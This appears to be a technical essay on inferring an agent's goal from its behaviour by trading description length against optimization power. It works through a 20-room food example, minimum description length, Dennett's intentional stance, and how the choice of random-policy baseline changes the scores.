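A goal's weight halves with every extra bit in its description and doubles each time the share of random policies that do as well as the given policy halves. The weight is therefore 2 to the power of the net score, so a goal whose net score is one bit higher than another's is twice as probable.

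They justify the formula with a Bayes net, a diagram of which quantities depend on which. It has the operator's utility function U, the operator's policy π, the score g that follows from both, and a noisy observation of that score, g′. The AI doesn't know π for certain and infers it from its world model WM. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(U \mid WM, g') \;\propto\; \sum_{\pi} P(g' \mid \pi, U)\, P(\pi \mid WM)\, P(U).$$

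They then replace P(U) with the simplicity prior and make P(g′|π,U) proportional to 2 to the power of g(π|U), which they describe as encoding strong prior knowledge that the operator has a high g. The result is the weighting above, averaged over the policies the operator might have. If the AI knows the operator's policy, only one term of that average remains.

In the diagram, U and π are independent until the observer takes g′ into account. Once the observer accepts that the operator is good at getting what they want, pairs in which π does well on U become more probable. This differs from the usual inference from behavior, in which a goal makes some actions more likely and the observer works backward from the actions. Nobody measures g′, which represents a belief the observer holds about the operator before looking at any particular goal.

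### Twenty rooms

To see how the formula works, suppose an agent walks through 20 rooms and goes left or right in each. Every room has food on one side, with no pattern to which side, and the agent finds the food every time. A policy is a list of 20 choices, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 policies, all equally likely under the baseline.

Suppose the goal "find food" takes 8 bits to state. Only one policy in 2²⁰ does as well as the agent's, so g is 20 and the net score is 20 − 8 = 12. The contrived goal, which rewards exactly these 20 choices, also has a g of 20. But stating it takes 20 bits to list the choices, plus c bits for fixed code that compares them with what the agent does, so its net score is 20 − (20 + c) = −c. The table sets c to 5 and assumes that a constant goal takes 2 bits and "avoid food" takes 10. Its last two columns describe a less careful agent, which finds the food in 17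 rooms.

| Goal | Bits to state it | g, 20 of 20 right | Net score | g, 17 of 20 right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find food | 8 | 20 | 12 | 9.6 | 1.6 |
| Do exactly what the agent does | 25 | 20 | −5 | 20 | −5 |
| Constant | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Avoid food | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0.0 | −10 |

On simplicity alone, the constant goal would be 64 times more probable than "find food". Including the factor for success makes "find food" about 16,000 (2¹⁴) times more probable than the constant goal and about 131,000 (2¹⁷) times more probable than the contrived one.

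The careless agent gets 17 of the 20 rooms right. There are 1,140 ways to get exactly 17 right, 190 ways to get 18, 20 ways to get 19 and one way to get all 20, so 1,351 policies do at least as well, or about one in 776 of all policies. So g is log₂ 776 ≈ 9.6, and subtracting the 8 bits for the goal leaves 1.6. "Find food" still comes first, but it is only about 12 times more probable than the constant goal.

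How impressive is a net score of 1.6, or of 12? For any single goal, the chance that a random policy scores at least x bits is at most 2⁻ˣ. To reach a net score of s on a goal of K bits, a policy must score K + s, and the chance of that is at most 2⁻ᴷ⁻ˢ. Adding up these chances over all goals gives at most 2⁻ˢ, because the weights 2⁻ᴷ in a simplicity prior add up to no more than 1:

$$\Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\big[\text{some } U \text{ has } g(\pi \mid U) - K(U) \ge s\big] \;\le\; 2^{-s}.$$

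At most one random policy in 4,096 has any goal with a net score of 12. For a score of 1.6, the limit is about one in three. Getting 17 rooms right is rare, but an observer who can search every possible goal should expect to find coincidences this large.

The contrived goal loses here partly because the food follows no pattern. If the food were always on the left, "go left" might take 5 bits to describe and would also score 20 bits, putting it ahead of "find food". Whether such a simple policy should earn 20 bits depends on the baseline, and a baseline that makes all policies equally likely is only one option.

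### Mistakes and exceptions

Gillen, Larsen and Crook expect the weighting to cope with irrational people because, they argue, a lower g will explain a person's lapses better than exceptions written into the utility function. The careless agent tests this. A rival goal is "find food, except in these three rooms, where you should avoid it". The agent pursues that goal perfectly and scores 20, which is 10.4 bits more than it scores on "find food". Picking out three rooms from 20 takes log₂ 1,140 ≈ 10.2 bits, slightly less than that gain, but the rival's description must also specify that there are exceptions and how many. If that takes 5 bits, the rival's net score is −3.2, and "find food" is about 27 times more probable.

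So the argument holds for scattered mistakes, but only because of that overhead. It fails when the mistakes have a pattern. Suppose the agent goes wrong in exactly the three rooms with a blue door, and "except behind blue doors" takes 6 bits. The goal with the exception then takes 14 bits and has a net score of 6, against 1.6 for plain "find food". Anyone using the formula would conclude that the agent dislikes food from behind blue doors, though blue doors may instead confuse it. Armstrong and Mindermann worried about this kind of error because human mistakes are often systematic.

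### The exponent and the exchange rate

Probability theory does not require the factor for success to be 2 to the power of g. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* raised the underlying difficulty soon after it appeared. Optimization power is calculated from the chance of an outcome at least as good as the actual one, which makes it much like a p-value in statistics. To judge whether an optimizer was at work, an observer needs to compare the probability of the actual outcome with an optimizer to its probability without one. In the reader's example, every optimizer is known to exert at least 100 bits, so an outcome with 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would do that well only one time in 1,024.

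The reader agreed that the measure would work if an optimizer were equally likely to exert any number of bits. The factor of 2^g in the weighting amounts to this assumption. When a goal has few ties, about half of random policies score between 0 and 1 bits, a quarter between 1 and 2, an eighth between 2 and 3, and so on. Multiplying by 2^g cancels this decline, so every band gets the same total weight. An agent that pursues U is then as likely to be barely better than chance as to be nearly perfect.

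That is a strange thing to believe about people, as Gillen, Larsen and Crook acknowledge in a footnote. They suggest that a realistic factor would rise quickly with g and then fall, because humans are intelligent but not perfect. A goal at which a person seems to succeed flawlessly would then lose weight. This would count against contrived goals, because they are constructed to fit a person's behavior perfectly.

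They also doubt that one bit of success should offset exactly one bit of complexity, and suggest finding the best rate by experiment on simple agents whose goals are known. Let β be the number of bits of complexity that one bit of success can offset:

$$P(U) \;\propto\; 2^{-K(U)} \cdot 2^{\,\beta g(\pi \mid U)}.$$

For the agent that finds the food every time, the rate β hardly matters. "Find food" beats the contrived goal at any β, because the two have the same g, and it beats the constant goal as long as β is above 0.3. The rate matters more for the careless agent. At β = ½, "find food" nets 4.8 − 8 = −3.2, and the constant goal wins with −2. At β = 2, "find food" nets 11.2, but the contrived goal nets 15 and the goal with three listed exceptions nets 16.8. "Find food" wins only if β is between about 0.63 and 1.46. If the rate is too low, the observer sees no goal in a competent but imperfect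 agent, and if it is too high, the observer interprets each of the agent's mistakes as a preference.

### What the score does not measure

Inverse reinforcement learning usually models random mistakes as noisy rationality, in which mistakes that lose more utility are rarer. Multiplying every utility by ten therefore makes the modeled agent err far less often. The score g uses only the order in which U ranks policies, so multiplying U by ten or adding a constant doesn't change g.

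The drawback is that g doesn't measure how much is at stake. Suppose the food in the first room is worth a million points and the food in each other room is worth one. An agent that gets only the first room right earns a million points. Half of all policies get that room right and so do at least as well, which gives the agent a score of 1 bit. An agent that gets only the first room wrong earns 19 points. The policies that do at least as well are the half that get the first room right, plus the agent's own, so it also scores 1 bit to five decimal places.

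A high score need not reflect much effort or skill either. One comment on Yudkowsky's post compares two tasks that each require producing ten million bits. In the first, no two neighboring bits may differ. Only all zeros and all ones satisfy this, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization power. In the second, the bits must form a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Vastly more strings do, so success scores lower, even though composing is hard and a few lines of code solve the first task. Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for someone who could only try random strings and learn whether each one passed, and that people think of it as easy because a short program for it comes to mind at once. In explaining the intuition this way, he concedes that the measure is about rarity. Another commenter imagined a village idiot who has more optimization power than Einstein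 because he has learned the password to an enormous abandoned bank account.

Measuring by rarity also limits how high an easily met goal can score. Another comment describes an AI whose only goal is that a coin not come up heads on its next flip. The AI can't show more than about 1 bit of optimization, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a structure around the sun to power a search for any sign that the coin survived. In the 20 rooms, an agent might care only about the food in the first room and choose at random in the others. Half of all policies find that food, so the agent's real goal scores 1 bit but takes at least several bits to state. The constant goal therefore beats it, however hard the agent works to get the food.

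### Why the negated goal loses

"Avoid food" has the lowest net score in the table for both agents. This may look like an answer to Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that a planner and reward function are about as simple as the same pair with both signs reversed. The score does separate a goal from its opposite. A random policy must do at least as well as π on U or at least as well on −U, and it does both if it ties. So

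$$2^{-g(\pi \mid U)} + 2^{-g(\pi \mid -U)} = 1 + \Pr[\text{tie}] \;\ge\; 1,$$

and the two scores can't both be above 1 bit. If a policy does much better than chance at finding food, it does no better than chance at avoiding it.

But the separation comes from the direction of the inequality in the definition of g. Someone could just as well score goals by how far a policy falls below random policies, using how often π′ does at most as well as π. The perfect food-finder would then score 20 bits on "avoid food" and 0 on "find food", and the observer would conclude that it hates food and is extraordinarily bad at avoiding it. Both rules fit the same 20 choices. Preferring the usual rule assumes that agents tend to do better than chance at what they want. This is an assumption about the planner, a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, and it enters the Bayes net through g′.

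The assumption that an agent does better than random policies is fairly weak, and hard to do without. Gillen, Larsen and Crook compare it to the assumption in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* that the person being observed is close to optimal. In that paper's experiments, treating agents as fully optimal sometimes worked better than learning their biases, when the agents were biased but not noisy. The paper's possible explanation is that a biased agent often still reaches the most rewarding place, so an observer who assumes optimality can identify it. The assumption of full optimality did badly when there was any noise in the agents' choices. A score based on beating random policies leaves more room for noisy choices.

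The chess program that loses every game is a harder case. Against a strong opponent, nearly every random policy also loses every game, so "lose" and "win" both score close to 0 bits, less than the number of bits needed to state either goal. Against an opponent so weak that a random policy has an even chance of winning each game, twenty straight losses score 20 bits for "lose" and still 0 for "win". If the two goals are equally long, the formula then makes "lose" about a million times more probable. But a programmer who finds a misplaced minus sign in the code that rates positions might say that the program is trying to win and has a bug.

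## Ascribing a goal as a way of compressing a policy

The net score, g(π|U) − K(U), is also a quantity in data compression. It is the number of bits a sender saves by describing a policy through a goal instead of listing its actions. Seen this way, ascribing a goal is worthwhile when it shortens the description of what an agent does. How often that happens depends on which other descriptions the goal has to compete with. (*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* draws a different connection, in which an agent that optimizes the world makes the state of the world, rather than its own policy, easier to describe.)

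### Two-part codes

Statisticians use compression to choose between hypotheses, a method called minimum description length. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the example of a 10,000-bit sequence with about four times as many zeros as ones that is otherwise random.

A two-part code can shorten this sequence. Suppose it contains exactly 2,000 ones. The sender first states that number, which takes about 13 bits. The sender then gives the sequence's position in an alphabetical list of all 10,000-bit sequences with 2,000 ones. This takes about 7,213 bits, because the list contains only a small fraction of all 10,000-bit sequences. The message takes about 7,226 bits instead of 10,000.

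In general, the first part states a hypothesis H in L(H) bits, and the second states the data D with the hypothesis's help in L(D|H) bits. The principle is to choose the H that minimizes

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H).$$

If H assigns probabilities to data, the second part takes −log₂ P(D|H) bits, so data with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. Grünwald's standard example is fitting a curve to n points. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass through all of them, but it needs a long description and usually predicts new points badly. A simpler polynomial that misses each point slightly gives a shorter total description. The contrived goal resembles the polynomial that passes through every point.

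### From rank to net score

Now let the data be a policy π and the hypothesis a goal U. The sender and the receiver both know the environment ζ, and there are N possible policies. The sender states U in K(U) bits. Both then rank all N policies by expected utility, from best to worst, breaking ties alphabetically, and the sender states the rank of π.

With a uniform baseline, a random policy does at least as well as π with probability 2 to the power of −g(π|U). So N · 2^(−g(π|U)) policies do at least as well, and the rank of π can't be higher than that number. Stating the rank takes at most log₂ N − g(π|U) bits, and the whole message takes at most

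$$K(U) + \log_2 N - g(\pi \mid U).$$

A plain table of the policy's actions takes log₂ N bits. Describing the policy through a goal U instead saves g(π|U) − K(U) bits, which is the goal's net score. Since log₂ N is the same for every goal, the goal with the highest net score gives the shortest message. That message is shorter than the table only if g(π|U) exceeds K(U).

For the agent that finds food in all 20 rooms, a table of choices takes 20 bits. Its policy ranks first under "find food", so the message needs only the 8 bits that state the goal. The policy also ranks first under the contrived goal, but that goal takes 25 bits to state. The constant goal takes only 2 bits, but all policies tie under it, so the rank is just a position in alphabetical order. That takes 20 bits, the same as the table, for a total of 22. For the agent that gets 17 rooms right, "find food" takes 8 bits and the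 rank takes 10.4, for a total of 18.4.

The rank contains everything about the behavior that the goal leaves out, including every mistake. The instruction "adopt the policy ranked 1,351st" is a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, so the message decomposes π into a planner and a goal. Ranking the policies from worst to best instead would favor the opposite goal, as reversing the inequality in g does.

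### What the rank assumes about the agent

This count leaves out the few bits needed to tell the receiver where the rank ends. A rank r that takes log₂ r bits corresponds to a probability of 1/r, but over about a million ranks the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to 14.4, and probabilities must add up to 1. Dividing them all by 14.4 fixes this and adds log₂ 14.4 ≈ 3.8 bits to every message.

The extra bits are the same for every goal, so they don't change which goal ranks first, but they reduce how much each goal saves over the table. "Find food" still saves about 8 bits for the perfect agent. For the careless agent, whose net score of 1.6 was already weak evidence, the message now takes about 22 bits, which is longer than the table.

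The same correction gives the weighting by 2^g a more familiar justification. *Finding Goals in the World Model* derives the weighting from a noisy observation of how successful the agent is. Apart from ties, it also follows from ordinary Bayesian inference if we assume that an agent with goal U follows the policy ranked r with probability proportional to 1/r. Such an agent would find all the food in 20 rooms about 7 percent of the time. An exchange rate of β between success and complexity corresponds to probabilities proportional to 1/r^β, and at β = 2 the agent would find all the food about 61 percent of the time. Choosing the exchange rate therefore amounts to assuming how competent agents are.

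*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that two-part codes are generally longer than necessary, and turns to a code that never transmits its hypothesis. A two-part code for a policy π is wasteful because a sender could describe π through many different goals, and each description uses up a possible message. But a receiver who wants to know the agent's goal needs the first part of the code, which specifies it.

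### Against the best possible code

A plain table is an easy competitor, because it takes 20 bits even if the agent always turns left. The hardest competitor is the shortest program that outputs π when given the environment, with length K(π|ζ). No goal can beat it by more than a constant, because the two-part message is itself most of such a program. Add a fixed routine that reads the goal, ranks the policies and outputs the one with the stated rank, and the result is a program for π. If L(r) is the number of bits for the rank, including the cost of marking where it ends, then

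$$K(\pi \mid \zeta) \le K(U \mid \zeta) + L(r) + c.$$

*Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) gives the general version for strings of bits. A string can be described in two parts, first a set that contains it and then its position in that set. This two-part description is never shorter than the string's shortest description by more than a constant.

The contrived goal comes within a constant of this limit. Its description needs a program for π and some fixed code, and π ranks first on it. (No goal can distinguish policies that differ only after histories that never occur, so those differences can be ignored here.) Putting the two facts together gives

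$$K(U_\pi \mid \zeta) \le K(U \mid \zeta) + L(r) + c + c'$$

for every goal U. However natural a goal is, its message can be shorter than the contrived goal's by only a fixed number of bits. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about the greedy planner has the same source. The utility function does none of the compressing. It is a wrapper around a file that was already complete.

This seems to contradict the example of the 20 rooms, where the description of "find food" was 17 bits shorter than that of the contrived goal. The contrived goal's description was longer because it listed all 20 choices without using the environment, which contains the location of the food. A description that uses the environment could instead reward the agent for doing whatever finds the most food. That might take 8 bits for "find food", 6 for a search routine and 5 for comparing actions, or 19 in total. "Find food"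 would then be 11 bits shorter, however many rooms there are. With a thousand rooms, it would be 997 bits shorter than the version that lists every choice.

A lead of 11 bits still makes "find food" about 2,000 times more probable, but the lead comes entirely from the lengths of a few routines. Those lengths depend on the programming language, so another language could reverse the lead. If an observer forbids descriptions of goals from consulting the environment, the lead could be as large as K(ζ) plus a constant, which helps only in a complicated world. But many real goals, such as getting home, depend on details of the world, and their descriptions would then have to include those details in full.

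### Breaking the tie

The same tie occurs in statistics. The set that contains only the observed string x takes about K(x) bits to describe and leaves nothing for the second part, so its total is as short as any. But it explains nothing, because it only repeats the data. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) breaks the tie by choosing, among the sets that give the shortest total, the one with the shortest program, called the minimal sufficient statistic. Vereshchagin and Shen justify this choice by pointing out that you can always move s bits from the second part into the first, by cutting the set into 2ˢ pieces and naming the right one, but you can't always move bits in the other direction.

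For goals, the rule would favor the 8 bits of "find food" over the 19 bits of its contrived imitation. But totals are equal only up to a constant, so the observer has to decide how large a difference still counts as a tie. The constant goal has the shortest first part, and its total in the 20 rooms is 14 bits longer than that of "find food". If the observer counts a 14-bit difference as a tie, the rule will select the constant goal, and the observer will conclude that the agent wants nothing.

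Some policies may have no sensible goal. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that some strings have essentially only two kinds of explanation. The first is the set of all strings of that length, or an arbitrary part of that set, and the second is the string by itself. The result carries over to policies because a goal and a cutoff define a set of policies. A policy like these strings has no goal between the constant one and the contrived one. However, random processes rarely produce such strings, and Vereshchagin and Shen consider it a philosophical question whether they exist in the real world.

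### Restricted codes and the price of computation

In practice, statisticians who use minimum description length choose a code of limited expressiveness, such as one that can describe only polynomials, and accept that it will miss some patterns. Grünwald explains that they don't use the shortest possible program because no algorithm can find it in general, and because with small samples the answer may depend on arbitrary details of the programming language. Comparing a goal with a plain table of actions is a similar restriction. If the goal gives a shorter description of the policy than the table does, the policy has some pattern that the goal captures, but another pattern might describe the policy just as well.

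Describing a policy by its goal, rather than by a table of actions, saves the most length in large environments. A table for a maze needs an entry for every square, and most such tables are incompressible. A rule that rewards reaching the exit stays the same length as the maze grows, and it applies unchanged to a new maze. If the rewards varied from square to square with no pattern, the reward function would be as long as the table.

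Limiting computation also changes the comparison. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss AlphaZero, a program that learned games such as chess from their rules and by playing against itself. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, so by Kolmogorov complexity the large trained network contains almost no information. Finzi and colleagues find that absurd and instead look for the shortest two-part code whose program runs within a time limit. Under such a limit, the output of a good pseudorandom number generator takes nearly as many bits to describe as real coin tosses, even though a short program and a short seed produce all of it.

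A time limit can also expose a contrived goal. Suppose that code to recognize checkmate takes 100 bytes, a program that trains a chess network takes 50,000, and the trained network takes a billion. With unlimited time, code for the contrived goal of playing exactly as the network plays can rerun the training program for each game it evaluates, so it needs only about 50,000 bytes. With a strict time limit, it has to include the trained network, which takes a billion bytes. Code for the goal of checkmate takes 100 bytes in both cases and runs quickly.

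But the limit can't apply to the whole message, because no receiver could rank every possible chess policy. This remedy charges for the time it takes to evaluate the goal and lets the receiver optimize for free. (Kosoy's measures of agency also put a price on computation.)

### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes the intentional stance, a method of predicting something's behavior by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and assuming it will act accordingly. He then considers a lectern that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but Dennett rejects the ascription because it adds no predictive power. People already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. "It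 does nothing" is also a shorter code for the lectern's behavior than a description of its beliefs and desires.

Ten years later, Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) made compression the test of whether a pattern is real. His example is a frame of 900 black and white dots that shows five black bars with some noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, and the bars are a real pattern if the description "bars, with the following exceptions" is shorter. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, naming the 225 exceptions one at a time takes about 2,200 bits, but identifying them together by their position in a list of all possible sets of 225 dots takes about 725. If half of the dots are wrong, the saving disappears.

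In a footnote, Dennett considers giving each 900-bit frame a name, such as "F", and sending only the name. This doesn't compress the frames in general, because a system that can name every possible frame needs names of up to 900 bits. A contrived goal for a patternless policy is likewise just a name for that policy, so ascribing the goal doesn't compress the policy.

Dennett also estimates that an observer who takes the intentional stance can usually rule out ninety percent of a chess player's legal moves. If the actual move is always among the remaining tenth, encoding it takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 fewer bits, which saves about 133 bits over 40 moves. The sender has to state the goal of winning only once.

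Kosoy likewise takes the requirement that the utility function and beliefs be simple to mean that the intentional stance is useful only if it compresses the agent's policy. Since describing a policy by a goal can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy, her criterion needs either a restricted code or a penalty on computation. She also suggests allowing only goals that concern the state of the environment, which would exclude rewards for the agent's own behavior.

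Dennett gives an example from the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off according to one fixed rule. A pattern of a few trillion cells can form a computer that plays chess. The rule and the starting pattern determine everything that will happen, but using them to predict a move means calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Treating the pattern as a chess player and looking for a good move for White takes vastly less computation.

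If the gain is only in computation, though, whether something has goals seems to depend on the observer. Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians who can predict human beings particle by particle and so don't need to ascribe beliefs and desires to them. Dennett replies that the Martians would still miss something objective. A stockbroker ordering 500 shares could dial and speak in countless different ways with the same effect on the market. The Martians predict the actual movements but don't see that the others would have had the same effect. This resembles the reason for preferring a larger set in a two-part code, since the goal picks out every policy that would achieve it, while the shortest program picks out only the one that occurred.

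In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) build a mathematical version of the stance. They combine an agent's beliefs and goal into an imagined environment with a success signal, and count an ascription as permissible if the agent's policy maximizes the chance of at least one success. As with contrived utility functions, every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some such environment. McGregor and colleagues say their framework can't yet rank one ascription above another. They suspect that a way to do so will come from bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited memory or computing power.

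Dennett doesn't think there is always a single best ascription. He imagines Jones, who bets on a simple pattern and budgets for many errors, and Brown, who has found a pattern in those errors and uses a more complicated rule. Both get rich, so Dennett counts both patterns as real. Suppose the careless agent visits 200 rooms and misses the food in 30, all behind blue doors. Ignoring the bits needed to mark where the rank ends, "find food" and a rank take about 127 bits, "find food, except behind blue doors" takes 14, and a table takes 200. Minimum description length selects the 14-bit message, while Dennett could accept both ascriptions of a goal.

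## How the choice of random policies changes the answer

A goal gets a positive net score only if few random policies do as well as the observed one. The examples so far used a baseline ξ that makes all policies equally likely, but other baselines are possible. *How to measure optimisation power* asks about scores like this one, "what exactly is meant by a million random tries?" The answer can change the same agent's score from 9 bits to more than two million.

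Data compression involves a similar choice. A baseline that makes all policies equally likely corresponds to describing a policy with a plain table, while the universal baseline, which favors policies with short programs, corresponds to describing it with its shortest program.

### Random tables, random actions and random programs

The uniform baseline fills in a table with one random action for every possible history. Another option is a policy that flips a coin at every step. Within a single run the two look the same, because no history occurs twice in a run. But g compares expected utilities, and the coin-flipper is a single policy with a single expected utility. In the 20 rooms, it averages 10 meals. It never averages 20, so an agent that always finds the food would have an infinite score. To get a finite one, we have to compare single runs and ask how often a run of coin flips brings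 at least as many meals as the agent gets. (Random actions are also the point of comparison for maximum entropy goal-directedness, which MacDermott et al., in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define.)

levin (2018), in *A universal score for optimizers*, noticed a paradox in comparisons with random actions. An agent picks a number from 1 to 10 in each round and earns that many points. It picks 8 every time. In one round, 3 of the 10 choices do at least as well, which gives the agent 1.7 bits. Over two rounds, 15 of the 100 possible sequences do at least as well, for 2.7 bits, and over four rounds 495 of 10,000 do, for 4.3 bits. Over ten rounds the score is 8.5 bits. The agent has found one decent answer and repeated it, yet its score keeps rising.

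Vanessa Kosoy suggested in a comment on levin's post drawing random programs for a universal computer instead of random actions. The program "always pick 9" then has a fixed chance of being drawn, and it beats the agent no matter how many rounds they play. If that program takes 12 bits, the agent's score can never exceed 12. A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* also proposes a Solomonoff prior with a simple reference machine, which amounts to the same thing.

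### A limit on the score

The universal baseline limits every score, not just those in repeated games. Whatever the baseline, a random draw may turn up π itself, and g can't exceed what that chance allows. If we draw policies by feeding coin tosses to a computer as its program, the tosses spell out the shortest program for π with probability 2 to the power of −K(π), so

$$g(\pi \mid U) \le K(\pi) + c.$$

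The constant c covers details such as how to treat programs that don't produce a policy. Subtracting K(U) from both sides gives a net score of at most K(π) − K(U) + c, so a goal can have a large net score only if its description is much shorter than the policy's.

The contrived goal can't meet this condition. Because $U_\pi$ encodes what π does wherever π can end up, a program of K($U_\pi$) bits plus a constant produces a policy that does equally well. The same argument about coin tosses then gives

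$$g(\pi \mid U_\pi) - K(U_\pi) \le c'.$$

This holds for every policy, simple or complicated.

The uniform baseline gives no such guarantee. If a policy makes n two-way choices in a fixed environment, its contrived goal scores n bits, however simple the choices are. The policy's net score is therefore at least n − K(π) − c, which is roughly the number of bits by which the policy can be compressed. An agent that goes left in a thousand rooms scores 1,000 bits on the goal "go left". If that goal takes 5 bits to state, the net score is 995 bits, even if the agent is only a mechanism that always turns left. Under the universal baseline, the net score is close to zero because a program that always goes left is about as short as the goal.

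In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky gives the similar example of a coin that always lands heads. Nobody needs to say that the coin wants to land heads, because "it always lands heads" already describes its behavior completely. The bound g ≤ K(π) + c also addresses the complaint that producing ten million identical bits counts as more optimization than composing a song. Under the universal baseline, the identical bits score at most the length of a short loop, while the song probably needs a much longer program.

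### Actions that do nothing

The uniform baseline also depends on how the observer lists the actions. The commenter AlexMennen pointed out to levin that merging several similar actions into one changes the score. Suppose each of the 20 rooms has six buttons that do nothing, and pressing one means missing the food. The agent now has eight actions in each room instead of two, and only one of them gets the food. Its score rises from 20 bits to 60, although it behaves as before. If the observer counts "press a button" as one action, there are three actions per room and the score is 31.7 bits. levin agreed with the objection but had no firm solution.

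A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes the same point about outcomes. If the outcomes considered include enough imaginary ways for the laws of physics to break, anything that leaves those laws intact will look like a very good optimizer.

The universal baseline is much less sensitive to useless actions. A program can specify once, in 6 bits, which two of the eight actions it uses, and then list its 20 choices. The buttons therefore add about 6 bits to the score instead of 40, and would still add only about 6 with a thousand rooms.

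### Hidden food and visible food

In the original example, the food in the 20 rooms followed no pattern and the agent found it every time. How much credit the agent gets under the universal baseline depends on how it found the food.

Suppose first that the food is always in the same places but out of sight, so the agent has to memorize the 20 positions. A program for its policy has to contain the list, which takes about 20 bits because the positions follow no pattern, so g is still about 20. "Find food" takes 8 bits to state, and its net score stays near 12. The contrived goal takes 25 bits, and its net score stays near −5.

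Now suppose the food is in plain view, someone moves it before every run, and the agent walks to whichever side has it. "Go to the food" is a short program, say 9 bits, so g is at most about 9. The net score of "find food" falls to about 1, which is hardly any evidence that the agent has a goal. The contrived goal still scores lower, at about −5, because wrapping that program in a reward takes 5 more bits, for a total of 14.

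With visible food, random tables and random actions give very different scores. A run of random actions has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of finding all 20 meals, so the agent scores 20 bits. A random table has to send the agent to the food after every history the agent might meet. There are two such histories in the first room, four in the second, and so on up to 2²⁰ in the last, for a total of 2,097,150. The table has an even chance of choosing correctly for each history, so the agent scores 2,097,150 bits.

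| Baseline | Net score of "find food", positions known by heart | Net score of "find food", food visible and moved each run |
|---|---|---|
| Random action tables | 12 | 2,097,142 |
| Random actions, comparing single runs | 12 | 12 |
| Random programs (universal) | about 12 | about 1 |

The net score is meant to show when ascribing a goal adds something. Yudkowsky's post allows talk of optimization only if no better description makes it unnecessary, and for the agent that looks for its food, the mechanical rule "go to the food" is such a description. For the agent that recites a list, an 8-bit goal accounts for 20 choices that otherwise have nothing in common. As a measure of skill, the last row seems to put the two agents in the wrong order, because the agent that looks will eat well in any building, while the one with the list will get about half the meals if anyone moves the food.

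The surplus therefore comes from information the agent has about its environment that the random programs lack. If the bank password has 40 random bits, a random program can produce it only by chance, so knowing it is worth about 40 bits to the village idiot. Einstein's general ability to solve problems contributes at most as many bits as there are in the program that produces it.

### Letting the baseline consult the environment

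The comparison is arguably unfair, because the agent with the list knows where the food is and the random programs have to guess. If each program instead receives a full description of ζ as an input, a policy π has a weight of about 2 to the power of −K(π|ζ).

This removes the advantage of knowing the list. A random program can now consist of the goal "find food" (8 bits) and a routine that searches for the best policy (6 bits). Such a program gets all the food, so the agent scores at most about 14 bits and its net score is at most about 6. With a thousand rooms, the net score would still be at most about 6, compared with about 992 if the programs had to guess.

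The same argument works for any goal whose best policy a program can compute, which is always possible in a finite environment. The program states U, searches through all policies and outputs the best one. That policy does at least as well as π, whatever π is, so

$$g(\pi \mid U) \le K(U \mid \zeta) + c.$$

If the programs can consult the environment, no goal can have a net score above a constant, however capable the agent is. The constant is the length of a search routine and depends on the programming language. Programs that can't consult the environment have to include a description of it, which takes up to K(ζ) more bits. The net score can then be at most about K(ζ) plus a constant. In a simple world K(ζ) is small, so even a capable agent can't score much.

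The universal baseline protects against contrived goals, but with full access to the environment it gives almost no credit to real ones. This is because it counts only the few bits needed to state the search, even if running the search would take longer than the age of the universe.

### Which environments to average over

The choice of ζ can matter as much as the choice of ξ. The agent with the list scores 20 bits if ζ is the building it knows. If ζ instead averages over every possible arrangement of hidden food, every policy gets 10 meals on average, so all policies tie and g is 0.

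Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, examined Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. Hibbard replaced these with environments that have a finite number of states and never return to the same state, and gave equal weight to all environments of the same size. He proved that all agents then have the same average reward. Every environment that gives a certain reward for an action in some state has a twin that gives a different reward there and is otherwise identical. Since the agent visits each state at most once, it cannot tell from what it has seen which twin it is in. Hibbard adds that the physical universe never returns to the same state either, because of the second law of thermodynamics, so this condition is less artificial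 than it looks.

A simplicity prior over environments avoids this tie, because in simple worlds the past helps predict the future. But a few environments can then determine almost the entire result. Hibbard shows that for any environment, there is a universal computer that gives it half the total weight and leaves almost none for all the others combined. Even with an ordinary computer, the prior favors toy worlds. Using an observer's current beliefs instead brings back the problem of the agent that is about to die.

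Some proposals fall between these extremes. Hibbard suggests writing the environments in an ordinary programming language, with a minimum and a maximum program length. Actions and observations would be numbers, so that similar actions tend to have similar effects, as they do in the physical world. *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* proposes starting with the simplicity prior and updating it on data from our universe, which would rule out worlds known to be unlike ours. One commenter objects that the agent itself should do the learning from data.

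The result for g depends heavily on which data go into the update. If the data include the positions of the food, the agent with the list gets its 20 bits. If they include only general facts about buildings and food, the list looks like a lucky guess and adds no bits on average. Both answers are legitimate, but an observer who wants to infer the agent's goal from its success needs to include the positions, because the agent's knowledge of the building is part of the evidence.

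### The search for a canonical baseline

The universal baseline still depends on a programming language, but switching languages changes g, like K, by at most a fixed number of bits. No such limit applies to averages over environments. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, even "do nothing", there is a universal prior over environments that makes the policy almost as good as the best possible one. This is the dogmatic prior again, under which any departure from the policy is expected to lead to low reward. Nearly all random action tables would then do worse than doing nothing, and an observer with a uniform baseline would give an idle machine a high score. The universal baseline limits this score because doing nothing has a short program.

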